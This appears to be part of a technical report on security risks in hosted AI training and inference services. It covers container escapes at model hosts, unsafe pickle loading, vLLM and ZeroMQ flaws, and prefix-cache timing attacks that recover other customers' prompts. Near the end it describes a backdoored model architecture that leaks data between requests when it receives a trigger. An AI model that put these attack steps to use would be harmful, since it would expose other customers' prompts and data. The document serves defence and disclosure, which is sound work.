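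*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus et al., 2024) compares NDIF's original design with two alternatives. Anthropic's internal tool Garçon let researchers run any code inside a model, which made sharing unsafe, so each user needed a separate copy of the model. Petals, a network of volunteers' computers, keeps the experiment's code on the researcher's machine and sends the hidden states there and back. In tests on a connection of about 60 megabytes per second, Petals and NDIF were about equally fast at ordinary inference, but NDIF was much faster when the experiment changed hidden states. At that speed, the 1.3 gigabytes from the earlier example would take about 22 seconds to send one way.

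One of the paper's examples uses a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and the prompt "The truth is the". The researcher sets three of the numbers inside one layer to 10, which makes the model reverse its meaning and produce a word like "lie" instead of "truth". The researcher writes this edit in ordinary PyTorch style. NNsight records each operation as a node in a graph instead of running it immediately, then sends the graph to the server as JSON. The server inserts the nodes into the model's computation and returns only the values the researcher asked to save.

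JSON contains only text, numbers and lists, so reading it doesn't by itself run any code. But opening an untrusted file in Python's pickle format can call arbitrary Python functions, as Alden (2024) explains in *Insecurity and Python pickles*.

NNsight let the graph contain any of PyTorch's 217 basic tensor operations. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say that researchers could express any experiment they could have written with PyTorch's standard tools for such work. Researchers gave up little except the freedom to run code unrelated to the model, but the provider had to trust that none of the operations would misbehave on unusual inputs.

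The paper describes two checks on a graph. The formal check rules out loops, so an edit may not read a value that depends on what the same edit writes. For example, an edit can use a value from layer 10 to change layer 20, but it can't use a value from layer 20 to change layer 10 in the same pass, because the model computes layer 10 first. This rule lets the server work through the graph in order.

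The other check uses a PyTorch feature that works out the shape and data type of each result without computing its values. It runs on the researcher's machine while NNsight builds the graph, and it helps honest users find mistakes early. An attacker could skip it by writing the JSON by hand.

Neither check limits how much memory or time an experiment uses. A graph with no loops and consistent shapes could still multiply every number in a list of a million numbers by every number in a second list of the same length. The result would have a trillion entries and fill 4 terabytes at four bytes each. A provider would need separate limits on memory and time, like those in OpenAI's sandbox.

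Other parts of the design kept users from damaging each other's experiments. Users worked with a copy of the weights, and their edits applied to one run and left the original model unchanged. A copy contains the same numbers as the original, so it doesn't keep the weights secret, but NDIF didn't need secrecy because it hosted open models. The paper suggests that companies with secret models could adopt the approach. They would also have to restrict what an experiment may save.

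Access control relied partly on the client. To submit a request, NNsight had to download a description of the model from Hugging Face, the main public library of models, where the model's owner decides who has access. This check fails if a user can build a request without that download.

NDIF no longer works this way. The software it released in November 2026 runs code that users submit. If the operator hasn't set up user accounts, the server by default treats requests as trusted and runs their code in the same process as the model and its weights. Such a request can also load a model that comes with its own code. NDIF intends these settings for people who run a server for themselves, and tells operators to set up authentication before anyone else can reach it.

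NDIF can run the code from each untrusted request in a new, separate process, but only one of its three installation methods turns this on. A separate process has its own memory but uses the same kernel, and NDIF calls this "process separation, not a security boundary". Anyone who offers such a server to strangers therefore needs one of the stronger sandboxes around it. Tinker's uploaded loss accepts only recorded mathematical operations, which makes it closer to NDIF's original design than NDIF's current design is.

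### OpenAI closes its fine-tuning service

OpenAI's graders are the most fully documented example of the small language and the sandbox, but the company is shutting down the service that uses them. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives three steps:

| Date | Who can no longer start training jobs |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organisations that have never fine-tuned a model |
| 2 July 2026 | Organisations that have not used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days |
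| 6 January 2027 | All remaining customers |

OpenAI gives no reason for the closure, either in this notice or in the part of its e-mail that a customer quoted in the OpenAI forum thread *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*. The customer guessed that OpenAI wanted to save money.

OpenAI announced in April 2026 that it would retire a group of older models. It said it wanted to improve reliability and make it easier for developers to choose a model. The group includes o4-mini, the only model that OpenAI's customers could train with reinforcement fine-tuning. OpenAI scheduled o4-mini and its fine-tuned versions to shut down on 23 October 2026, almost eleven weeks before the last date for new training jobs.

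These customers are worse off than Tinker's were when Thinking Machines retired its Llama models, because OpenAI runs fine-tuned models only on its own service and doesn't let customers download them, so they can't keep using an adapter elsewhere. The graders are easier to move because they are only JSON and Python, and Microsoft uses almost the same format. Microsoft lists reinforcement fine-tuning as generally available for o4-mini and in private preview for GPT-5.

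## What does refusing customer code prevent, and can plain data still take over a server?

Some hosting companies accept much more customer code than a grader and let customers upload complete models or containers. From 2024 on, security researchers opened accounts with several of these companies, uploaded their own programs and tried to get out of the space the provider had given them. In most cases they could have reached other customers' work.

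Most of these researchers work for companies that sell cloud security products, so they gain from alarming findings. But the providers acknowledged the flaws and fixed them.

### Models and containers as a way in

Hugging Face lets visitors try many of the models in its public library on its servers. In early 2024, any user could upload a model, and Hugging Face would load it and answer prompts with it. Researchers at Wiz copied the language model GPT-2, altered its file so that loading it would run their commands, and uploaded it. When they sent the model a prompt, Hugging Face's server loaded the file and ran the commands.

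The commands ran inside a container, but the researchers could use them to get the host machine's cloud identity, the credentials that authenticate a machine in Amazon's cloud. With that identity, they could act as one of the machines in the cluster and read secrets stored there. According to Wiz, an attacker could then have reached other customers' models. The researchers recommended a setting that blocks containers from getting the machine's identity.

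Hugging Face did scan uploaded files and put a warning on dangerous ones. It ran them anyway.

Hugging Face also hosts customers' applications, called Spaces. The customer supplies a Dockerfile, a list of instructions for building a container. Wiz found that the finished application ran in tight isolation, but the build step, which also ran the customer's commands, did not. From the build step, the researchers could read or overwrite any container image in an internal store that served many customers. An attacker could have replaced another customer's application with an altered copy. The recommended fix was to require a login for the store. Hugging Face says it has resolved all the issues the researchers exploited.

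Replicate, another hosting company, runs models that customers package as containers. Its containers were harder to escape, and the researchers couldn't easily reach the host machine even with full control inside their own container. But the container shared its network with one of Replicate's helper programs, which exchanged unencrypted messages with a central queue. According to Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models*, this queue held many customers' requests. The researchers had no password for it, but they could insert commands into the helper's open connection. They tried this on a request from a second account of their own, read both the prompt and the answer, and changed the answer. An attacker could have done the same to any customer.

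Replicate had known that the messages needed encryption. According to the company's own account, *Shared network vulnerability disclosure* (nickstenning, philandstuff and zeke, 2024), it had missed the shared network and so thought the isolation of its containers gave it time to add encryption. On 2 February 2024, less than a day after discussing the problem with the researchers, it removed the network privileges that the attack needed. It has encrypted all internal traffic from customers' containers since 20 February, and it found no sign that anyone else had used the flaw.

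The business software company SAP runs customers' own training code in its AI Core service, so the researchers could run code there without exploiting a flaw. A proxy blocked nearly all network traffic from their container. SAP also stopped customers from running programs as root, the user with full privileges, but allowed every other user ID. One of those IDs belonged to the proxy, which did not filter its own traffic.

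Beyond the proxy, SAP's internal services accepted requests from anyone who could reach them. Wiz's *SAPwned* lists six file stores without passwords that held customers' code and training data in folders sorted by customer number. Another service let any visitor install software, and the researchers used it to become administrators of the whole cluster. They could then have read other customers' models and the credentials customers had given SAP for their accounts at Amazon and elsewhere. SAP fixed the first flaw on 16 February 2024, but the researchers bypassed the fix twelve days later using two new flaws. SAP finished fixing the flaws on 15 May.

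Google's Vertex AI, which Unit 42's *ModeLeak* examined in November 2024, kept the damage within one customer's project. Customers could run their own training code there or deploy a model with its own container, and Google ran both under service identities with more access than the employee who started the job. An employee with permission to start a training job could read every storage area and database table in the project. A malicious model could copy all the customer's other deployed models, including adapters that Google's console does not let customers export. The researchers also downloaded container images from Google's internal stores, but couldn't tell how much was exposed there.

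The attacker can also be an outsider. Unit 42 points out that a customer might unknowingly download and deploy a malicious model from a public library. Google fixed both flaws, and the researchers advised customers to keep test projects separate from live ones.

A later flaw in the same service did let one customer attack another. Google's upload library put each model into a storage area with a predictable name, and Google's servers then collected it from there. The library checked that the area existed, but not who owned it. Hadad (2026), in *Pickle in the Middle*, showed that a stranger could create the area first, receive the victim's model and swap it for a malicious one in the roughly 2.5 seconds before Google's servers collected it. The stranger's code then ran when the victim deployed the model, and it could read other models from the same project. The attack worked only if the victim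 had not yet used the default storage area in that region. Google first added a random part to the name, then added an ownership check in version 1.148.0 of the library, released on 15 April 2026.

### A flaw in software that many providers share

Containers need help from the host machine to use a GPU. Many providers use the NVIDIA Container Toolkit for this, so one flaw in it can affect many companies at once.

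Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes such a flaw, catalogued as CVE-2025-23266. When a container starts, a helper from the toolkit runs outside it with full privileges. In versions up to 1.17.7, this helper inherited settings from the container image, including one that tells a program to load extra code. Whoever wrote the image could therefore run code as root on the machine and read or change the data and models of every customer on it. Building such an image took three lines of instructions. The flaw has a severity score of 9.0 out of 10.

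The researchers reported the flaw to NVIDIA in May 2025 through Pwn2Own Berlin, a hacking contest, and NVIDIA published its security bulletin on 15 July. They had already used an older flaw in the toolkit, CVE-2024-0132, against real providers. The older flaw arose because the toolkit checked that all the folders it was about to connect lay inside the container, then connected them one at a time, and the first connection could change where the next one led.

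According to slides by Ben-Sasson and Riancho, both of Wiz, the older flaw gave them the password for Replicate's central queue, which they had already reached once another way. At the cloud company DigitalOcean, they found credentials for a cluster of more than 700 machines, which put customers' models, source code and secrets within reach. They advise providers to add a virtual machine or a stronger sandbox such as gVisor rather than rely on containers alone.

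### What fixed operations would have excluded

A service like Tinker would have blocked nearly all of these attacks at the first step, because its customers don't supply containers, training programs or model files. The last column of the table shows the flaws that would have remained beyond that step.

| Case | How the attacker's code got in | Would fixed operations have kept it out? | Weakness that would remain |
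|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face models | A model file that ran code | Yes | Containers could obtain the machine's identity |
| Hugging Face Spaces | Build instructions | Yes | An image store without a login |
| Replicate | A container | Yes | An unencrypted queue for all customers |
| SAP AI Core | Training code | Yes | Internal services without passwords |
| Vertex AI, 2024 | Training code or a container | Yes | Service identities with too much access |
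| Vertex AI, 2026 | A swapped model file | Yes, but not the swap | Uploads to storage that a stranger owns |
| NVIDIA toolkit | A container image | Yes | A helper that trusts the image |

The weakness in the toolkit does no harm if the provider writes every image itself, but the upload flaw from 2026 could also affect a service that accepts only datasets. If the service chose predictable storage names, a stranger could read or replace a customer's training examples without running any code on the server.

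These cases can't show how much safer fixed operations are on average, because the researchers picked services that run customers' code, expecting weak isolation there, and nobody has reported a comparable search of services like Tinker. They show that a provider's internal network may be poorly defended even when the company has worked hard to keep attackers out of it. SAP blocked the researchers' first attempts to reach its internal network, but they got past the block using a user ID that SAP had overlooked.

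An attacker who found another way in, such as a bug in the program that reads customers' requests, would meet the same unprotected queues and file stores. That attacker could even start closer to other customers' data. At Replicate, the researchers started in their own container and had to find a way to that data. A shared inference server processes many customers' prompts together, so an attacker who takes over its process can already read the memory that holds them.

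### How loading a file can run a program

A program keeps its data as objects in memory, but it can only send or store bytes. Turning the bytes back into objects is called deserialization. Some formats describe the objects as plain data. Python's pickle format instead stores instructions for rebuilding them, one of which calls a function named in the file. This lets pickle restore almost any Python object, but it also lets the file's author choose a function that runs commands on the machine that loads the file.

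Loading an untrusted pickle file is therefore close to running an untrusted program. Hadad explains that a program can't protect itself by inspecting the result, because the function has already run by then. Scanners check the file for suspicious functions before it is loaded, but they have to recognise every dangerous one. VirusTotal (2025), a malware-checking service, announced in October 2025 that it was adding support for three such scanners.

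Pickle became common for model files because PyTorch used it to save them. But storing weights doesn't require such a powerful format, because weights are large arrays of numbers. To load them, a program needs only each array's name, shape, number type and position in the file.

The safetensors format stores only these things. A file begins with a table in JSON that describes each array, and the rest consists of the numbers. Take the matrix B from the earlier LoRA example, with 4096 rows and 16 columns. At two bytes per number, it needs

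4096 × 16 × 2 = 131,072 bytes

If the table gives B a different length, or a position beyond the end of the file, the reader can reject the file before loading anything. The format has no way to name a function. Nicolas Patry developed it, Hugging Face offers it as the secure alternative to pickle, and the security firm Trail of Bits has audited it.

Safetensors has not fully replaced pickle. After the findings about its servers, Hugging Face considered banning pickle files but decided against it because many people still used them, often for low-risk tests. It kept the scanners and warnings, added more isolation where models run, and said it might end support later. A public model library has to consider its users' habits, but a provider that accepts adapters for a few known models has less reason to allow pickle, since an adapter contains only arrays.

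A safe format protects the machine that loads the file, but it doesn't verify that the file contains the right numbers. If the victim in the Vertex AI attack of 2026 had used safetensors, the stranger's file couldn't have run code, but the victim would still have deployed the stranger's model. Safetensors also doesn't cover the other files that usually come with a model, such as its settings and its tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), or the Python code that comes with some models.

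### Numbers that corrupt memory

In November 2025, vLLM, a widely used open-source inference server, turned out to have a flaw in a feature that accepts only numbers. A language model first converts each token into a long list of numbers called an embedding. vLLM could let customers send embeddings directly, which is useful for prompts that no sequence of words can express.

The customer sent the embeddings as a file in PyTorch's format. According to *CVE-2025-62164 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, vLLM loaded these files without checking them well enough. The problem was with sparse arrays, which store mostly-zero arrays compactly by listing only the nonzero numbers and their positions. For example, a sparse array might put 3.2 in the seventh place of a list of ten. If the position given is 5,000 instead and the software doesn't check it, the server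 writes 3.2 into memory that belongs to something else. PyTorch had stopped checking positions by default, and vLLM didn't check them either.

Such a write can crash the server. A carefully chosen one might make it run the attacker's code, though the advisories call this only a potential consequence. OSV's *CVE-2025-62164* (2025) rates the flaw's severity at 8.8 out of 10 and lists the privileges an attacker needs as low. In practice, an ordinary customer's access is enough, as researchers quoted in Underhill's *Critical vLLM Flaw Puts AI Systems at Risk of Remote Code Execution* (2025) also pointed out.

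The flaw affected versions from 0.10.2 until 0.11.1, which turned the feature off by default. GitLab's *GHSA-mcmc-2m55-j8jj* (2026), a January advisory, calls this fix insufficient because attackers could still crash any server whose operator had turned the feature back on. vLLM then added further protection. The first fix was still sensible for operators who didn't use the feature, since it removed a risk that brought them no benefit.

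Safetensors has no sparse arrays, so the same mistake could not have happened with it. Tinker also avoids the problem, because its customers send token numbers and the server looks up the embeddings. Losses on hidden states, such as those Fireworks offers, could bring the problem back if they require the server to accept arrays of derivatives from customers.

### Messages between the server's own parts

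An inference server also has to read messages sent between its own processes. A large model may be spread over several GPUs, each with a separate process, and these constantly exchange instructions and data. Many servers send the messages through a library called ZeroMQ, whose Python version includes a convenient function that receives a message and immediately unpickles it.

The function is safe only if every sender is trustworthy. In 2025, Oligo Security reported that several inference servers used it on network connections that required no login, so anyone who could reach one could run code on the server. The Hacker News (2025) traces the problem to Meta's Llama framework, where it is listed as CVE-2024-50050. Meta fixed its own version in October 2024, but the same pattern appeared in vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve and Modular's Max Server.

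The flaw spread because developers copied files from one project to another, which is common in open-source software. Fixing the original doesn't fix the copies. A provider that ran two different inference servers could have had the same flaw in both.

A customer who can call only a few operations cannot directly reach these connections unless the provider exposes them to the internet by mistake. The flaw is more useful to an attacker already on the internal network. The researchers at SAP got onto the internal network through customer code, and an attacker at a fixed-operation service might do so through a faulty parser, a program that interprets incoming data. Ratings of the Meta flaw may have ranged from 6.3 to 9.3 out of 10 because its severity depends so much on who can reach the connection.

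The provider can fix this without restricting customers, by requiring each process to identify itself and sending the messages in a format that carries only data. Ben-Sasson and Riancho write that their team has also found vulnerabilities in Ollama and NVIDIA's Triton, two other programs for running models.

### Which inputs need the fewest parsers?

A provider has to parse some input, but it can choose which kinds to accept. Each kind needs its own code on the server, and some need far more code than others.

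| Input | What the server has to interpret | What a bad input could do |
|---|---|---|
| Token numbers | The request itself and a list of whole numbers | Refer to a token that doesn't exist |
| Loss weights and advantages | A list of decimal numbers | Ruin the customer's adapter |
| Text | Character encodings and the tokenizer's rules | Take very long to process |
| Chat messages | A template as well as the text | Run commands, if customers may supply the template |
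| Images | A decoder for each file type | Fill or corrupt memory |
| Prompt embeddings | A file format for arrays | Corrupt memory, as in vLLM |
| Adapters | A weight file and its settings | Run code, if the server accepts pickle |

Token numbers are the easiest to check. If a model's vocabulary has 150,000 tokens, the server only has to confirm that each number lies between 0 and 149,999. Loss weights can be harder to check because the customer may want any ordinary decimal number. The server can still reject infinite values and the special value "not a number", which would spread through the whole calculation.

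A service that accepts text has to convert it into tokens before the model can use it. With Tinker's training operations, the customer's machine does this. Cloudflare's example request contained plain text, so the server side has to tokenize it. This poses a modest risk because tokenizers apply complicated rules to untrusted text, and a badly written rule can take a very long time on an unusual input.

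Chat messages also need a template, which defines how to combine them into one continuous text with markers that show who is speaking. Many open models come with a template written in Jinja, the language NVIDIA warned about for its dataset tool. If the provider uses only templates it has reviewed, a customer's message is just text to insert. The risk rises sharply if a customer can send a template with the request or upload a model that includes one. Even a template that stays within Jinja's restrictions could contain three nested loops of 10,000 rounds each, which would take a trillion steps.

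Images require the most complicated parsers. Each file type has its own decoder, often written in a language that doesn't prevent a program from writing outside its own data, and one wrong length in a file can cause the same kind of damage as the sparse arrays in vLLM. Compression also lets a small file take up a lot of memory. An image of 50,000 by 50,000 pixels takes up 7.5 gigabytes in memory at three bytes per pixel, but if it shows a single colour, the file may be under 10 megabytes. A limit on upload size would let it through, so the server has to read the stated dimensions and refuse the image before decoding it. Video adds more formats. If a customer sends a web address instead of a file, the server has to check it in the same way as the address of an endpoint grader.

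Since December 2025, Tinker's customers have been able to send images as well as tokens and numbers. The list of operations barely changed, but the amount of code that handles customers' data may have grown considerably. The number of operations is therefore a poor measure of how exposed a service is.

Uploaded adapters are manageable if the server accepts only safetensors and checks that the matrices B and A have the right shapes for the model. A service can avoid uploaded adapters altogether by loading only checkpoints it saved itself, as Tinker does when a customer resumes a run. By contrast, Tinker's experimental uploaded loss adds the customer's formula to what the server has to interpret.

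Some parsing can move to the customer's machine, as the loss function did. The customer could decode an image and send a plain grid of pixels. For a 1,000 by 1,000 image at three bytes per pixel, the server would only have to check that it received 3,000,000 bytes. An attacker could skip a file check that runs on the customer's machine, but a server that reads only plain grids would never parse a complicated file, whatever the attacker sent. The upload would be larger, since a compressed photograph of that size might need a tenth as much data.

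A provider that prefers to decode images itself can use a separate process that handles one customer's file at a time, holds no passwords and returns only pixels. An attacker who took over the decoder would then be confined to an isolated environment, much as the researchers were when they started at Replicate. Whether the attacker could get further would depend, as it did there, on what else shares the network.

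## What can one customer learn about another on shared hardware?

A customer who finds no bug to exploit can still send ordinary requests and observe the responses. On shared hardware, other customers' activity can affect those responses, mostly their timing.

### Why providers mix customers' requests

Each time a model generates a token, the GPU has to read the weights from its memory. For a model with 8 billion weights at two bytes each, this means reading 16 gigabytes. If 32 customers each need a token, the server can read the weights once and use them for all 32, so it combines requests from different customers in one batch.

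Customers with different adapters can share a batch too. If x is the input from customer i, and Bᵢ and Aᵢ are that customer's adapter, then

(W + BᵢAᵢ)x = Wx + Bᵢ(Aᵢx)

The server computes the first term for all customers together and adds the second term for each customer separately. Thirty-two separate copies of the model would take up 512 gigabytes, while one copy with 32 adapters takes up about 20 gigabytes if each adapter is 0.8 percent of the model's size, as in the earlier rank-16 example.

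In this calculation, each customer's result depends only on that customer's input. But customers share the GPU's time and memory, and the easiest way for one to learn about another's prompt is through a part of memory called the KV cache.

### How a cache reveals a prompt

When a model processes a prompt, it computes numbers called keys and values for each token and uses them again for every later token. They depend only on that token and the ones before it, so two prompts that start with the same tokens have the same keys and values up to the point where they differ. A server with a prefix cache keeps the keys and values after answering a request and reuses them when another prompt starts the same way.

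vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* explains how that server finds a match. It divides the prompt into blocks and gives each block a label, computed from the block's tokens and the label of the previous block. A change in the first word therefore changes every label. As *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) points out, labels of this kind normally depend on the text alone and not on who sent it, so one customer's request can match another's.

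vLLM does include the adapter's identity in the label, because the same text produces different keys and values with a different adapter. A customer with a private adapter therefore shares no cached prompts with outsiders. Customers who use the plain base model might, and so might colleagues who use the same adapter.

In *Where the Savings Go*, Sun and Xiao (2026) found that a match saved 68 milliseconds for 1,024 tokens and about 300 for 4,096, or roughly 0.07 milliseconds per token, with an 8-billion-parameter model on one Nvidia L40S GPU. Suppose a company's support assistant starts every prompt with the same 4,096 tokens of instructions, and an attacker has what may be a copy of them.

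| Request | Tokens the server must process | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
| The company sends the instructions and a 100-token question | 4,196 | 294 ms |
| The attacker sends the same instructions and a different 100-token question | 100 | 7 ms |
| The attacker changes the first word and tries again | 4,196 | 294 ms |

The times exclude network and queueing delays. The attacker can infer from the fast second reply that someone has recently used these instructions, but not who. This evidence disappears when the server clears the entry, usually within a few minutes to a day.

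How much a match matters depends on the text. Sun, Cai and colleagues note in *KeyPooling* (2026) that a match can confirm that a supposedly leaked system prompt is genuine, or that someone is working on a particular document.

Some services report cache reads directly, so customers don't need to time replies to detect them. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* describes a field in each reply that gives the number of tokens read from the cache. The bill also distinguishes reads from writes, because in the September 2026 price list Claude Opus 5 costs $6.25 per million tokens to write to the cache and $0.50 to read from it. Revealing cache reads is harmless as long as a customer's requests can match only that customer's own earlier requests.

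### An audit of 17 providers

In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether commercial services kept customers' caches separate, using their own accounts as both attacker and victim. The victim account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters up to 25 times. The attacker account then sent a prompt with the same first 95 percent and a different ending, and asked for a single token so that the response time would mostly reflect how long the server took to read the prompt. They also timed prompts that nobody had sent before, for comparison.

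The researchers collected 250 response times for possible matches and 250 for new prompts, then applied a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the share of replies in each group that has arrived by each moment. If 70 percent of the possible matches but only 10 percent of the new prompts had arrived after 200 milliseconds, the gap would be 0.6. The test finds the largest such gap and calculates the probability that chance alone would produce one at least as large. The researchers reported caching only if that probability was below one in 100 million, with stricter limits where they ran several tests.

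They tested 17 providers in September and October 2024.

| Finding | Providers |
|---|---|
| Cache shared between all customers | Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity, Replicate |
| Cache shared only within an organisation | Anthropic, and OpenAI for GPT-4o mini |
| No caching detected | Amazon, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Groq, Hyperbolic, Mistral, OctoAI, Together AI |

At OpenAI and Azure, the cache shared between all customers belonged to an embedding model, not a chat model. Embedding models turn text into numbers for search. The way the cache reused prompts also revealed that each token in this model is affected only by the tokens before it, as in a chat model. OpenAI had kept this secret.

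Gu and colleagues informed the providers in October 2024. At least five made changes, such as ending the sharing between organisations or updating their documentation. OpenAI fixed its model before the paper came out.

The test can miss a cache. DeepSeek had one and reported cache matches in its replies, but the researchers couldn't detect it from response times. The other providers in the last row may also have had caches. DeepSeek's reported matches showed that it didn't share cached entries between users.

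A real attacker would also have a harder task than the researchers, who could repeat the experiment with hundreds of fresh prompts. Sending a guess puts it in the cache, so the attacker's second attempt may match the first one instead of the victim's prompt. Gu and colleagues tried and failed to recover an unknown prompt one token at a time because they couldn't reliably detect one additional matching token.

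### Recovering a prompt token by token

Wu, Zhang and colleagues did this on their own server in *I Know What You Asked* (NDSS 2025). Their attack, PromptPeek, uses the order in which replies arrive instead of their exact timing. The server ran SGLang, set to handle first whichever waiting request had the longest cached beginning.

Suppose the victim's prompt starts with "Imagine you are an IT expert", and the attacker already knows "Imagine you are". The attack finds the next token in four steps:

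1. A language model on the attacker's computer suggests likely next words, such as "a", "an" and "the".
2. The attacker sends a batch of identical dummy requests ending in an absurd word, then one request for each suggestion, then more dummies.
3. The server now has the dummy text in its cache as well as the victim's prompt. The dummies and the request with "an" each match four tokens, while the wrong suggestions match only three.
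4. The server answers the wrong suggestions last. The reply to "an" arrives between the two groups of dummies, which shows that it was correct.

In one example, an attacker who knew the template of a health prompt recovered the user's sex, age, weight and height in 60 requests. Guessing is much harder without such background knowledge. Recovering the token "Frank", from a question about the Frankish Kingdom, took 4,093 requests without it and 24 with it. These counts exclude dummy requests.

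The paper reports a 95 percent success rate when the attacker knew nothing about the prompt, but this counts partial recoveries as successes. Of 180 prompts from a commercial marketplace, the attack recovered 56 completely, 102 in part and 22 not at all. It completely recovered 899 of 1,000 simpler instructions.

PromptPeek also needs a server that favours cached prompts, keeps them for as long as memory allows and accepts many guesses. Wu and colleagues ran it on a single GPU, where every guess reached the right cache. They did not test public services, where a guess might go to a different machine. On their server, the attack recovered less with more than 200 simulated users, because new requests pushed the victim's prompt out of memory.

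By 2026, SGLang handled requests in order of arrival by default, which removes the signal PromptPeek relies on. Other attacks don't depend on the order in which requests are handled. *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024) described leaks through the timing of shared caches, and Sun and Xiao list its attack as needing about 113 queries per token.

### Separate caches and their cost

The simplest remedy is to give each customer a separate cache. Anthropic never shares caches between organisations. On its own API, but not on Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, it also separates the caches of workspaces within an organisation.

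In vLLM, a request can include a cache salt, an extra value that goes into the label of the first block. Each label depends on the one before, so a different salt changes them all. A request can then match only blocks cached with the same salt, so outsiders who don't know a customer's salt can't test for that customer's prompts. W&B's *Prefix caching* describes the same option on a hosted service. Customers are safer if the provider sets a salt for each account, since many will never set one themselves.

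Estimates of how much separate caches reduce performance vary widely. The vLLM project says salts protect customers "without compromising performance". *CachePrune* (2026) says that ending all sharing between users removes most of the benefit of caching. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that its system, which shares only text it judges harmless, handles up to 2.66 times as much work as systems with separate caches. Both papers propose alternatives to full separation, which gives them a reason to emphasise how much it reduces performance.

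The disagreement is largely about how often customers send the same text. If 100 customers use an AI coding tool whose prompts all start with the same 4,096 tokens, a shared cache processes that text once, in about 300 milliseconds, while separate caches process it 100 times, using 30 seconds of GPU time, and store 100 copies. If each customer's prompt is different, separate caches require no extra processing or storage. Gu and colleagues expect most prompts to differ between customers, but coding tools have made long identical beginnings more common since their audit.

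### Customers behind a reseller

A provider can separate customers only by account. Many companies resell access to a provider's models, often sending all their customers' requests through one account. The provider then treats those customers as one and lets them share a cache.

Sun and colleagues tested whether accounts share a cache, using pairs of accounts they controlled. One account, Alice, sends a long random text. The other, Bob, sends the same text, then Alice repeats it, and Bob sends an unrelated one. If Bob's first request and Alice's repeat both have cached tokens and the other two requests have none, Bob has read from Alice's cache. If only Alice's repeat has cached tokens, the two accounts' caches are separate.

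The researchers tested five open-source programs that pass companies' requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. None gave each customer a separate provider account by default, and all five let customers who shared an account match each other's prompts. The researchers found the same problem on OpenRouter, a large commercial reseller, in 12 of the 28 model listings they tested. Those 12 carried about a third of the eligible traffic. On one commercial route, they recovered eight tokens in a row from a test text they had planted. This text was easier to guess than a real prompt because it had an average of only four possibilities per token.

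Resellers can't always solve this by opening more accounts. Anthropic allows 100 workspaces per organisation, so a reseller with more than 100 customers has to put some of them in the same workspace. Sun and colleagues propose giving each customer a separate label that applies only after the public part of the prompt. Customers of a coding tool could then share its standard instructions but not what they typed themselves. In their model, this raised costs by 1.7 to 2.5 percent.

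It would still reveal which public instructions someone was using.

### Why hiding the matches doesn't work

A provider could instead keep one shared cache and delay the fast replies so they look slow. This would still save GPU time, but customers would no longer get faster answers. Sun and Xiao show that the saved time is still visible in other requests.

Inference servers work in steps, and vLLM on the researchers' GPU processes up to 2,048 tokens per step. The attacker first sends a long request to keep the server busy. They then send a probe containing 16 tokens of the suspected text and, say, 48 new ones, followed by a "listener" of 2,000 new tokens.

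| | Suspected text in the cache | Not in the cache |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens to process for the probe | 48 | 64 |
| Tokens to process for the listener | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Total | 2,048 | 2,064 |
| Steps needed | 1 | 2 |

A match on just 16 tokens is enough to save the listener from waiting for another full step. In the experiment, the listener's reply came after about 153 milliseconds with a match and more than 300 milliseconds without one. Delaying the reply to the probe doesn't prevent the attack, because the attacker doesn't need that reply.

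The measure of success is the attacker's "advantage", the chance of answering "cached" when the text is cached minus the chance of that answer when it isn't. On an idle server, this short attack had an advantage of about 0.985. A longer version with many listeners reached at least 0.98 for texts of 256 tokens or more, even while the server replayed real traffic at up to half its capacity.

Even a low false-alarm rate can produce many false alarms when most of an attacker's guesses are wrong. The researchers report a rate of at most 0.61 percent for the longer attack. If an attacker tests 10,000 texts and 100 of them are in the cache, about 60 of the 160 positive results could be false alarms.

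The attack also needs a short interval without other customers' requests. For a 1,024-token text at half capacity, the attacker had to send 51 requests within about 76 milliseconds. The attack worked less well when the service spread requests over several servers. With four servers and no attempt to route similar prompts to the same server, a single probe was almost useless. Sun and Xiao used their own servers, so they haven't shown that the attack would succeed against a commercial service.

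They also tested random delays. Reducing the attacker's advantage to 0.1 on an idle server required average delays of 0.15 to 4.9 seconds per reply, often far more time than the cache saves. They prove a more general limit as well. If customers benefit from text that others have sent, what they observe must differ from what they would have observed without that text, and an attacker can look for the same difference. A provider that wants no leak can keep the time savings for itself by holding every reply until it would have been ready without sharing. Otherwise it has to separate the caches, as Sun and Xiao recommend.

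### When results depend on the batch

The attacks so far use the server's timing, its reports and the order of its replies, but leave the answers unchanged. In some models, however, one customer's input can change another customer's result.

In most mixture-of-experts models, each token's own numbers determine which sub-networks, or experts, process it. In expert-choice routing, each expert instead picks the tokens it scores highest from the entire batch, up to a fixed number. A victim's token can therefore displace an attacker's token in the same batch, which changes the attacker's result.

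Yona and colleagues showed in 2024 that an attacker can use this kind of routing to recover another customer's prompt. The attacker guesses the victim's next token. A correct guess gets the same score as the victim's own token, and the way the software breaks the tie reveals the match. The attacker must repeatedly get into the victim's batch, and the model must use this routing with a limit that applies across customers. The demonstration used a version of Mixtral cut down to two layers. A provider can prevent the attack by applying the limit to each customer's tokens separately.

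Other mixture-of-experts models still leak information through timing. Sun and Xiao's attack worked on one of them, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, with an advantage of at least 0.948 at up to half capacity.

In 2025, Küchler and colleagues described how someone who designs a model's architecture could hide an operation in it that copies data from one request in a batch to another. The attacker then sends a request with a secret trigger and receives part of another customer's data in the answer. This works only if the provider runs the attacker's architecture, because weights alone can't move data between requests that the provider's own program keeps separate. A service that accepts only adapters for models it has checked is therefore much less exposed than one that runs any model from a public library.

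A similar but smaller effect can happen by accident. Some servers save memory by rounding numbers to a coarse scale. If they choose one scale for the whole batch, a very large number in one customer's request makes everyone else's results less precise. Küchler and colleagues found published models with this weakness. A provider can look for such problems by running the same request alongside different requests and comparing the results, although rounding differences can also have harmless causes.

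### Does shared training leak more?

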